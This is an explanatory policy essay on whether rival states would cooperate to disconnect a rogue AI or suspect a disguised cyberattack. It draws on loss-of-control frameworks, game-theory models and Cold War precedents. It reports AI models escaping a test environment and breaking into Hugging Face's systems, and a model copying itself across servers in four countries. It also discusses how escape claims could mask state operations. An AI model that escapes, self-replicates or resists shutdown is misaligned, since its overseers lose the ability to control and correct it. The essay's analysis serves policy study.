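# Would Rival States Cooperate Against a Rogue AI, or Suspect a Disguised Attack?

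## What joint action against a rogue AI would involve

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and resists or evades their attempts to stop it. An AI model is a set of files that can run on suitable machines in any country, so one company's rogue AI could quickly become a problem for several governments. The United States and China matter most because together they produced almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024. Russia also matters because it is a capable cyber power and has long been at odds with Washington. The three could share what they know and switch off the affected machines together, or they could mistake a rival's call for help for a disguised attack, meaning an offensive or spying operation presented as an emergency. The question is no longer wholly hypothetical. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's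 technical report, the company's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Rogue AI and loss of control

Governments usually speak of "loss of control," meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by international experts, uses the term for scenarios in which nobody controls a general-purpose AI system and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system tries to undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making their own decisions. A rogue AI is an example of active loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while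 others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would detect the problem in time.

Other definitions are less strict. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal such events, cites one from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, under which control is lost when the operator can no longer prevent unintended outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. It also describes a scale from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The lowest band, deviation, covers harm too small to have national consequences. Bounded loss of control is severe and hard but not impossible to contain, and strict loss of control is permanent. Apollo's researchers proposed the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) after reviewing definitions from AI, defence, aviation and nuclear power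 and finding none that policymakers could readily apply. Two governments can therefore promise to warn each other of a "loss of control" and still disagree about whether one has happened.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, follows the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition in separating incidents where recovery would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Governments need a response plan for the first kind. No response plan would help with the second, so governments have to prepare by hardening infrastructure until recovery from the same incident would be possible, though extremely costly. Gruetzemacher divides the costly incidents into accidental and adversarial ones. Accidental incidents arise from the way systems are connected, as when many AI agents interact faster than people can supervise them. Automatic circuit breakers,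 like those that halt trading in a stock market crash, suit these incidents. Adversarial incidents involve a system that intentionally undermines human control and adapts to countermeasures. Gruetzemacher recommends responding to these with escalating measures that authorities keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

The measures fall into three classes of severity. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres, breaking up networks and coordinating with other countries. Class 2 means turning off critical infrastructure such as electricity, and accepting catastrophic damage to avert something worse.

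### Why one government cannot finish the job

Switching off a computer requires knowing which one to switch off and having authority over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes disconnection as a practical safeguard for a model on known infrastructure, but a much weaker one once the activity crosses into other systems and organisations. National borders add a legal obstacle, since the US government can order an American data centre to cut the power but not one in Shanghai or Moscow.

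Copies make this worse, because a complete copy of a model does not depend on the original. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an openly available model was given a single instruction to spread. It copied itself from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without further human help. The researchers had built the target servers themselves and made them easy to break into, so the experiment shows what the model could do under favourable conditions and is little evidence of whether a model would try this unprompted. But the last copy was fully functional, and shutting down the Canadian server would not have stopped the copy in India.

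If a government shuts down every copy of a rogue AI on its own territory, the copies abroad can keep working and spread back. Gruetzemacher sees two options: coordination between states, or one state violating others' sovereignty to reach the machines itself. Most of the literature doesn't explain how coordination would come about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, includes a short scenario that assumes states will cooperate. In it, a rogue AI copies itself to many rentable servers and kills hundreds of people in a cyberattack, after which the international community deletes every copy.

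### A case in three countries

Suppose a company in the United States develops a model that gets out of the company's network during testing. The model rents servers from commercial providers in China and Russia and installs copies of itself on them, and the copies begin looking for more machines. Nobody in the company or the US government ordered this. The company tells Washington, and Washington asks Beijing and Moscow to shut the copies down. The request is honest, but Beijing and Moscow have only Washington's word that nobody ordered the escape.

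In Gruetzemacher's terms, this is an adversarial incident, and it calls for Class 1 measures because it already extends beyond one data centre. It also falls within what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period when a capable system has escaped but still depends on machines that people can identify. The window closes once the system has spread its copies widely enough.

### The steps of joint disconnection

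Joint disconnection means that two or more states shut down or isolate servers, accounts or network links at the same time to contain a single threat. In the three-country case, it would take six steps, each of which would have a drawback for the state receiving the request.

1. Washington warns the other two that the model is loose, when it escaped and what it can do. Most of the cost falls on the sender, which admits a failure and describes an ability that it might have preferred to keep quiet. But a useful reply is revealing too. If Beijing answers that it noticed the copies yesterday, Washington learns something about how well China monitors its networks. China and the United States agreed in September 2026, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported, on an incident channel that could carry such a warning.

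2. The governments exchange indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let a defender find an intruder. These include network addresses and file fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, so that identical files give identical codes. Searching for a match is easy enough. To be of help to the others, though, Beijing and Moscow would have to report what they found, and so disclose which of their own systems the copies had entered.

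3. Chinese and Russian providers close the accounts and shut down the rented servers. While a rogue AI stays inside data centres this is fairly simple technically, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), and it becomes much harder once the system has reached personal computers. The two governments would have to look into customer records and perhaps share them. They would also have to give up something valuable, since each has a working copy of an advanced American model sitting on its own territory and a good reason to study it before deleting it.

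4. Network operators filter routes. The internet consists of many separate networks that tell one another which addresses they can reach, and an operator can refuse to carry traffic to or from listed addresses. Beijing and Moscow would be applying a list that a rival had largely written. If the list contained mistakes, or worse, they would be blocking legitimate services of their own.

5. If filtering fails, governments cut links, disconnecting a data centre, a region or a whole country. Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, has examined the most drastic version, a shutdown of the internet through its routing system, its domain names (the directory that turns web names into addresses) or its physical connections. Each method faces formidable technical barriers and would badly disrupt essential services, and because the internet has so many alternative paths, none is likely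 to work completely. Gruetzemacher's answer is that a partial cut can still disrupt a rogue AI, although copies would probably go on spreading. The states that cut their links would pay in lost trade and communications.

6. Everyone confirms the result. Beijing and Moscow would have to prove that the copies are gone, with server logs or by letting foreign inspectors or their software into data centres. Even that might not settle the matter. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that verifying that nobody has copied a model's files further would be extremely difficult, and that a dangerous model could very likely run on a group of computers that no authority monitors. Gruetzemacher adds that restoring connections before the threat is gone returns everyone to where they started, since a dormant copy can start up again. So the three governments would have to agree on when to reconnect as well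 as when to disconnect.

Each step on the list would require more of Beijing and Moscow than the one before. A state could accept the warning and close a few accounts at little risk, but inspection would let a rival see inside its data centres.

### What each capital can see in the first hours

Of the governments involved, the US would know the most about how the incident began, but the company would have that information first. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, notes that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. In the first hours, US officials would know roughly what the company had told them: which model escaped, what its logs recorded, and perhaps the addresses of the rented servers. They could not tell whether the copies in China and Russia were still running or had moved, or whether a Chinese or Russian agency had found one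 and kept it.

Beijing has access to the machines, and through the provider it can see the account, the payments, the processor load and the network traffic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a joint statement by AI researchers from many countries, describes access to cloud computing and hardware as a significant way to see who is using computing power, for what and where, though an account can be under a false name. Researchers also have tools for identifying which model is running on a machine, such as hidden marks in its files or output. These are often informative, although a determined adversary can get around them. Even if they worked perfectly, they would only confirm what Washington has already told Beijing, that an American model is running on Chinese servers. Beijing would still not know whether an American official put it there, because the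 evidence on that is inside a company and a government that it cannot search.

Moscow is in the same position with the servers on its own territory. Neither Moscow nor Beijing can easily check what Washington has told the other, or whether the other is really shutting anything down, so the two would have to act at the same time without knowing for sure what the other was doing.

### Attribution

Attribution means working out, and then stating, who is responsible for a cyber operation. Investigators work it out from evidence such as accounts, payments, code and intercepted messages. Whether to state it is a political decision, and a government may be privately sure for months before it says anything. Even the victim may have little evidence at first. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face initially disclosed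 an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not identify the source.

In the three-country case, an investigator could reach one of three findings. The copies may be a rogue AI acting on nobody's orders. They may be a state operation, in which a government placed them deliberately and the escape story is a cover. Or criminals may have stolen the model and used it to make money. These categories can overlap, since a model that criminals release might later escape their control.

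How states respond to an attack depends heavily on who or what they find responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises RAND ran in 2025, in which former officials, serving officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. They faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was behind it, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The players saw that they could not mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres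 that might be compromised.

The exercises had no Chinese or Russian side, and halfway through, the organisers told the players that AI agents were responsible. In the three-country case, nobody would tell the Americans this, and they would have to convince two rivals of it as well as themselves.

Some expect that a common danger would lead the United States, China and Russia to share intelligence and work together to disconnect the AI's copies. Others expect that China and Russia would see a US request for cooperation as a disguised attack and refuse it. Still others expect each government to cut its own networks off from the rest of the internet without waiting for anyone else.

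## The view that a shared danger would bring rivals together

People who expect cooperation argue from states' self-interest. Unlike a rival's cyberweapon, an AI outside anyone's control serves no government, so Washington, Beijing and Moscow would all have reason to want it gone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares this danger with two older risks of arms races, which are falling behind a rival and starting a war. One side can hope to come out of those ahead. If people lose control of an AI far more capable than they are, no state wins, because the AI may end up dominant.

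The argument that a shared danger would bring rivals together can rest on self-interest alone. Many scholars of international relations assume that states put their own survival first. One of them, Nathan Sears, quoted in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), reasons that no state can outlive humanity, so a threat to everyone is a threat to each state. Katzke and Futerman accept this but argue that a government may run a small risk of universal disaster to avoid a larger risk of defeat. In their example, the US sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the US doesn't, so the US goes ahead. In an emergency, a government reasoning this way would weigh the danger from the AI against the danger from the rival asking for help.

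### Who makes the argument

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, makes this case in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He includes a powerful AI with aims its makers never intended among the dangers that the two countries must discuss directly. He doesn't expect this to be easy. The two governments took more than a year to agree on a simple statement, in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and agreeing with Washington meant breaking with Russia, which had opposed similar wording elsewhere. Concern about shared risks didn't displace the rivalry, either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that senior Biden officials said in private that every move and every risk came back to keeping China from winning.

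The left-leaning Center for American Progress published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shortly before the September talks between the two governments. It argues that the two sides don't need to trust each other as long as both understand how severe the risk is. The Chinese Communist Party would want to protect its hold on power, which a rogue AI could threaten by causing chaos across the country. The think tank supposes that Beijing believes it can control Chinese companies and worries more about an American company rushing out a model. If so, Beijing would want American warnings but would also be inclined to blame Washington for any rogue AI.

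In April 2026 three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing, speaking about loss of control over AI at two forums and in private meetings. They were Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they say they came away convinced there was a basis for structured talks. They argue that neither the United States nor China can manage the risk alone and that common cause "is not a concession."

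Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing say much the same. Their centre has held 14 rounds of Track II dialogues with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, since October 2019. In these talks, experts from rival countries meet without officially representing their governments. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian reports that many experts on both sides have similar worries and increasingly agree that some risks are too large for any one country. Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Xiao also warns that governments may increasingly mistake a system failure for hostile intent, which is a reason to doubt that cooperation would follow.

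Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), gives his personal views in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He argues that a shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails. He cites joint action on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation, and a recent UN convention against cybercrime, as evidence. He also supports a global compact that would include collective responses to extreme AI risks.

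None of these writers quite proposes that rival states disconnect a rogue AI together. Most want talks, shared research or slower development, and some want less than that. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of information about emerging threats and of ways to test whether a model can evade control. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and access to American models. The experts who attend dialogues on AI risk are likely to be more open to cooperation than the officials who would have to order a shutdown. Nearly all the proposals are about Washington and Beijing, with little on what Moscow would do.

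The premise that nobody gains from a rogue AI is also questionable. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send copies of itself to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that American and Chinese interests align on human survival but diverge over less extreme outcomes, where each side cares about its relative position. An escaped model that had so far damaged only American companies would be one of these less extreme cases, and Beijing might think it had little to fear.

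### A game with two stable outcomes

Game theorists call a situation like this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The second name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose the US and China must each decide whether to join in disconnecting a rogue AI, without seeing what the other does. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the US payoff first in each pair.

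| | Beijing joins | Beijing stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington joins** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Washington stays out** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

If both join, the threat ends and each gets 10. If Washington joins alone, it disrupts its own networks and reveals what it knows while the AI's copies in China keep running, so it gets 0. Beijing still faces the AI but has kept its networks running and learned something about America's, so it gets 6. If neither joins, both still face the AI but keep their secrets, so each gets 4.

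If Washington expects Beijing to join, it would get 10 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it joins. If it expects Beijing to stay out, it would get 0 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it stays out. Beijing faces the same choices. Joining together and staying out together are therefore both stable, because neither government gains by changing course alone.

Let *p* be the probability Washington assigns to Beijing joining. Joining is worth 10*p* on average, and staying out is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*. Joining is better only if 10*p* is greater than 4 + 2*p*, which requires *p* to be above one half. So Washington could prefer joint action to every other outcome and still be right to stay out, if it thought Beijing would probably stay out too.

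The argument that a shared danger would bring rivals together depends on what each government expects of the other, and in 2026 those expectations were low. According to the Center for American Progress, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, rejected a pause in AI development, arguing that the Chinese wouldn't pause. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem.

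A greater danger makes cooperation easier. Suppose the AI is so destructive that every outcome except joint disconnection is worse by 12 points. Joining is then the better choice whenever *p* is above one fifth. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about a race to build superintelligence. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that even quite imperfect ways of checking on a rival could be enough.

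But the threshold also rises if joining alone does more damage. Suppose, in the original table, that a lone joiner gets −8 because it has given a hostile state a way into its networks. Washington should then join only if *p* is above three quarters. Adding Russia also raises the threshold. If copies left in any one country could spread back to the others, Washington would need both rivals to join. With the original payoffs, if Washington thought the two were equally likely to join and would decide independently, it should join only if it put each one's probability of joining above about 71 percent.

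If staying out is worth more than 10 when the other side joins, perhaps because a working copy of the model is so valuable, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by staying out whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma about racing to build AI and revises the payoffs. It lowers the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring lasting dominance. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint. This supports cooperation only weakly, since a state with any doubt about its rival would still do better by racing. The paper therefore recommends verification and penalties, and adds that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

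If the danger is great enough, racing may no longer be a stable outcome. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the assurance game, and when it is high, only restraint is stable. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and China.

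The firms in the model can see each other's progress and respond to it, so a firm that pauses can rely on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. Joint disconnection could work similarly. If Beijing could see that Washington had really shut its machines down, it would compare payoffs of 10 and 6 and shut down its own. But Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. Governments trying to contain a rogue AI would face such a delay during the first hours.

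### Smallpox and nuclear locks

A common enemy has brought the United States and China together before. The Oman Observer's *US, China have a common foe. It’s not the USSR* (2026) recalls that President Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong led to a tacit alliance against the Soviet Union, and suggests that growing global disorder is now a shared threat to the two countries. But that alliance was against Moscow, whose cooperation would be needed against a rogue AI.

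Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, uses disease as a model for AI risk. The best-known case of Cold War rivals fighting a disease together is the campaign against smallpox. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate it. The organisation adopted the goal in 1959 but made slow progress until 1967, when it began an intensified campaign under an American epidemiologist, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the US provided money and staff, especially in West and Central Africa. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

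While the Soviet Union was helping to eradicate smallpox, it was also secretly developing the virus as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who later moved to the US. So a state can help to wipe out a threat around the world and keep some of it at home. Beijing or Moscow could likewise delete most copies of a rogue AI and store one.

The other Cold War case concerns permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. From late that year American officials described the idea openly, hoping Moscow would hear of it and fit locks of its own, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. They kept the detailed designs secret and could not check what Soviet engineers did with the idea. Similar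 cooperation with China was fragile. American and Chinese weapons scientists worked together on guarding nuclear materials from 1994 until 1999, when a congressional report accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets and the exchange ended.

These precedents support the general claim that rivals can cooperate on survival, but they are a poor guide to an emergency. Smallpox was declared eradicated 22 years after Zhdanov proposed the effort, and Moscow had time to consider the locks. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the AI model copied itself across four countries in less than three hours.

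Neither case required the two sides to open their networks to each other. Soviet vaccine went to countries where people were still catching smallpox, and nobody had to inspect a Soviet laboratory to use it. The disease was also easy to recognise by its rash, so a request for help against it could hardly be a cover for an attack. The Conficker and WannaCry computer worms are closer comparisons, because they spread through the networks of rival states. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Brundage and Werner suggest as a model, is also closer, because American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

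Katzke and Futerman cite work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to show that a state is keeping its promise may also expose its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect limits on building superintelligence to largely avoid this problem, because a project to build it would be separate from the rest of the economy. But a rogue AI on rented servers would be running alongside ordinary businesses, and perhaps alongside government work.

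The Cold War cases also differ from the assurance game because the side that moved first took little risk. Each vaccination helped reduce smallpox whether or not the other superpower contributed, and safer Soviet weapons benefited the US even if Moscow gave nothing in return. Some kinds of help against a rogue AI are similar. The Center for American Progress argues, for example, that the US might publish some of its methods for keeping models under control even if China published nothing, because Chinese models could become safer as a result. But a state that acts alone in shutting down data centres and cutting network links suffers the full disruption for little benefit.

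## The view that a request for help would look like an attack

In the assurance game, both governments know they face a rogue AI, but in the three-country case, Beijing and Moscow would have only Washington's word for it. People who expect suspicion point out that a spy or saboteur would ask for the same help as an honest government.

### Why defence can look like attack

Scholars of international relations call this problem a security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, its rivals can't be sure the steps are only protective, and they respond with measures that leave everyone less safe. ISSF's *Roundtable 10 6* traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. The dilemma is most dangerous when offensive and defensive weapons look alike and when attacking is easier than defending.

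Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applies the idea to hacking. A state that wants to be able to damage a particular foreign network usually has to break in long beforehand to study the system and tailor its code to it. If the victim discovers the intruder, it cannot easily tell a precaution from the start of an attack. States also break in for defence, to learn what a rival's hackers are planning, and that access is enough to do harm. Buchanan observes that the hackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at Sands Casino needed no more access than a defensive intruder would.

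One of Buchanan's examples comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The US National Security Agency traced a group of Chinese hackers to their own computers and broke into five of the machines. It obtained the source code of the hackers' tools and information about their future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. This helped American defenders block the hackers. The purpose was defensive, but a Chinese official who discovered the intrusion would have seen American spies inside Chinese computers.

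These break-ins were secret, whereas Washington would be asking openly, which counts in its favour. But it would be asking for things that intruders normally have to steal. Buchanan expects a government that finds an intruder to judge the intrusion by how much it trusts the other state, how important the network is and how much it fears intrusions in general. If Beijing and Moscow judged a request the same way, they would start with little trust in Washington, and they would resist much more if the request went beyond rented commercial servers.

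### How the request could be abused

Governments have planted evidence to mislead investigators before, so Beijing would have to consider that the whole emergency might be staged. It could suspect at least five kinds of abuse.

Washington might offer Beijing a program that scans data centres for copies of the escaped model. The program would have to read files, memory and network traffic on many machines and send back what it found, so it could also look for military plans. Even a bare list of file fingerprints could be used to spy. If one fingerprint belonged to a Chinese hacking tool instead of the model, Washington would learn where the tool was when Beijing reported a match.

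If the model were spreading through a software flaw, Washington might send Beijing a patch to repair it. The patch could also add a hidden way into the software. Engineers could inspect it, but a thorough inspection takes time, and Washington would be saying there was none to spare. Even if the patch contained no hidden code, Washington could claim that it did after Beijing had installed it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025), suggests that China could use a similar tactic by planting malicious code in American AI training, or merely claiming to have done so, and that the US might then be unable to trust its own models.

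A shutdown could keep a country from detecting intruders in its networks. Defenders rely on software that collects records from across a network, and when operators isolate a data centre or cut a link, records from whatever lies behind it may stop arriving. Washington would know when this was going to happen, because it would have proposed the time. The shutdown itself could also be Washington's whole aim. If its list included the data centres where a Chinese company was training its next model, Beijing would be halting the project on a rival's behalf.

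Beijing's replies could serve as a target list, since they would identify the machines the copies had entered and perhaps the weaknesses they had used to get in. An attacker needs this kind of knowledge and, as Buchanan explains, usually has to gather it covertly and well in advance.

A claim of lost control could also excuse a deliberate operation. A government could send an AI agent into a rival's networks and, if the rival noticed, announce that the agent had escaped from a test. It could point to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and to similar incidents disclosed by Anthropic, another American AI company, as Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. Each such case makes both honest and false warnings easier to believe. A request that Beijing quickly delete the copies would even suit a cover-up, because the deletion would destroy the evidence.

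### When a suspicious government should comply

A government that suspects a trick may still do better by complying. Let *p* be the probability that the request is honest. Let *B* be the loss that complying would avert if the request is honest, and *D* the loss that complying would cause if it is disguised. On average, complying gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*D*, so it is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. Rearranged, the condition is:

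*p* / (1 − *p*) > *D* / *B*

The left side is the odds that the request is honest. A probability of one half gives odds of 1, and three quarters gives odds of 3. Expressed as a probability, the threshold is *D* / (*B* + *D*).

Suppose *D* is 40 and *B* is 100. The odds must then exceed 0.4, so *p* must exceed 40/140, or about 0.29. Above that threshold, Beijing should comply even if it thinks the request is probably a trick, because a real rogue AI would be much more dangerous than the trick.

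But *B* is only the benefit that complying adds. If Beijing could avert 70 of the 100 by acting alone, for example by cutting off its own networks, then helping Washington would avert only the other 30. The odds must now exceed 40/30, or about 1.33, so *p* must exceed 0.57. Although the rogue AI is as dangerous as before and the trick as harmful, Beijing should now refuse unless it thinks the request is probably honest. Suspicion is therefore most likely to prevail in a state that believes it can protect itself. It is also likely to prevail if the request involves sensitive systems. If a trick involving military networks would do 300 in harm, *p* must exceed 0.75 even with *B* at 100.

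The rule so far does not account for the possibility that an honest request may be mistaken. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes a false alarm from that spring, during the US war with Iran. An American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which drew on four people familiar with the episode. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the four said armed personnel were preparing to board.

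Officials called the operation off after they looked more closely at the intelligence. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about material related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst had then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made them look more reliable than they were. One source said the episode "almost started a war." The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so the story rests on anonymous sources.

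If the account is right, American officials sincerely believed something false about a Chinese ship and were close to acting on it. They could make the same kind of mistake about a Chinese server. Beijing would then disrupt its networks for nothing, though a trick would do it more harm. Suppose Beijing loses 10 from the disruption, *B* is 30, *D* is 40, and there is a one in two chance that the request is honest and correct. That chance contributes an average gain of 15 from complying. If the remaining chance is all deception, it contributes an average loss of 20, and Beijing should refuse. If it is all honest error, the average loss is only 5, and Beijing should agree. The incident therefore gives Beijing a reason to check American claims, but a weaker reason to refuse help altogether.

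### Whether to expect sabotage

How much a government should suspect a trick depends partly on whether great powers are likely to attack each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that they are. They expect that if one power sought a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and that knowing this would deter every power from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

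Their ladder of escalation begins with spying on AI developers. The next step is covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's files, degrading its training or making its chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants follow, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. Much of the covert sabotage could pass for bad luck, since the results of training are hard to predict even when nobody interferes.

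A government that took this theory seriously would have a reason to see a request to shut down data centres as further sabotage. It would also have a reason not to send such a request. Under the theory, a rival threatens other states' survival whether it loses control of its AI or keeps control of a very powerful one. If Washington admitted that its model had escaped, it would give Beijing and Moscow grounds to attack the project that produced it.

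Delaney breaks the theory of mutual sabotage into three claims, taking the US as the leader and China as the saboteur. China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 percent likely). If so, it would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent). If that happened, the US would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent). Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that mutual sabotage works as Hendrycks and colleagues describe. One reason for doubt is that China would fear retaliation, and another is that there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes intolerable.

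But suspicion doesn't depend on the third claim, because a state has reason to be wary of a rival that is likely to attack, whether or not the attack would change policy. On Delaney's figures, the chance of serious Chinese sabotage is 0.7 × 0.6, or about 42 percent. Smaller attacks are presumably even more likely, since, as Delaney notes, cyberattacks between states are already normal, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would be a drastic change.

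Other objections also mainly concern open attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. These points do little to rule out covert tampering, which is cheaper and easier to deny. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the theory's critics, argues that states cannot rely on a rival's assurances. For example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

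The theory mostly predicts that states that are behind will sabotage the leader. The US was ahead in 2026, so the theory gives Washington more reason to distrust a request from Beijing or Moscow than it gives Beijing or Moscow to distrust one from Washington. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a rival, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. Chinese suspicion has more to do with American efforts to stay ahead.

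### Distrust before any emergency

In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Jake Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap." The two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, the American limits on what technology China can buy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the US had sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China had sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

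American proposals have sometimes given China grounds for this reading. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for cooperation with China to slow AI development. In the same essay, ABC News reported, he argued that the US should slow China's progress and keep restricting its access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed Chinese experts' view that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI want to contain China.

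State media are a poor guide to what leaders think in private, and Sullivan believed President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were convinced that AI required some form of cooperation. These complaints are all about proposals to limit AI development, whereas a request to delete an American model from rented Chinese servers would not limit any Chinese capability. If Washington then asked China to close large data centres, that would look much more like containment.

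Each side also sees the other as a habitual hacker. When reporters asked President Trump whether he had raised cybersecurity with Xi at their May 2026 summit, he said that he had, and that Xi had talked about American attacks, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

American distrust would matter most if the escaped model were Chinese and Beijing were asking for help. When the US planned new AI talks with China after the May summit, Semafor asked senators about them. Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. Democrat Andy Kim and Republican James Lankford were open to the talks. In the Los Angeles Times article, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said almost no American policymakers supported formal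 talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden and was at the Geneva talks, doubted Chinese claims to have little interest in building human-level AI.

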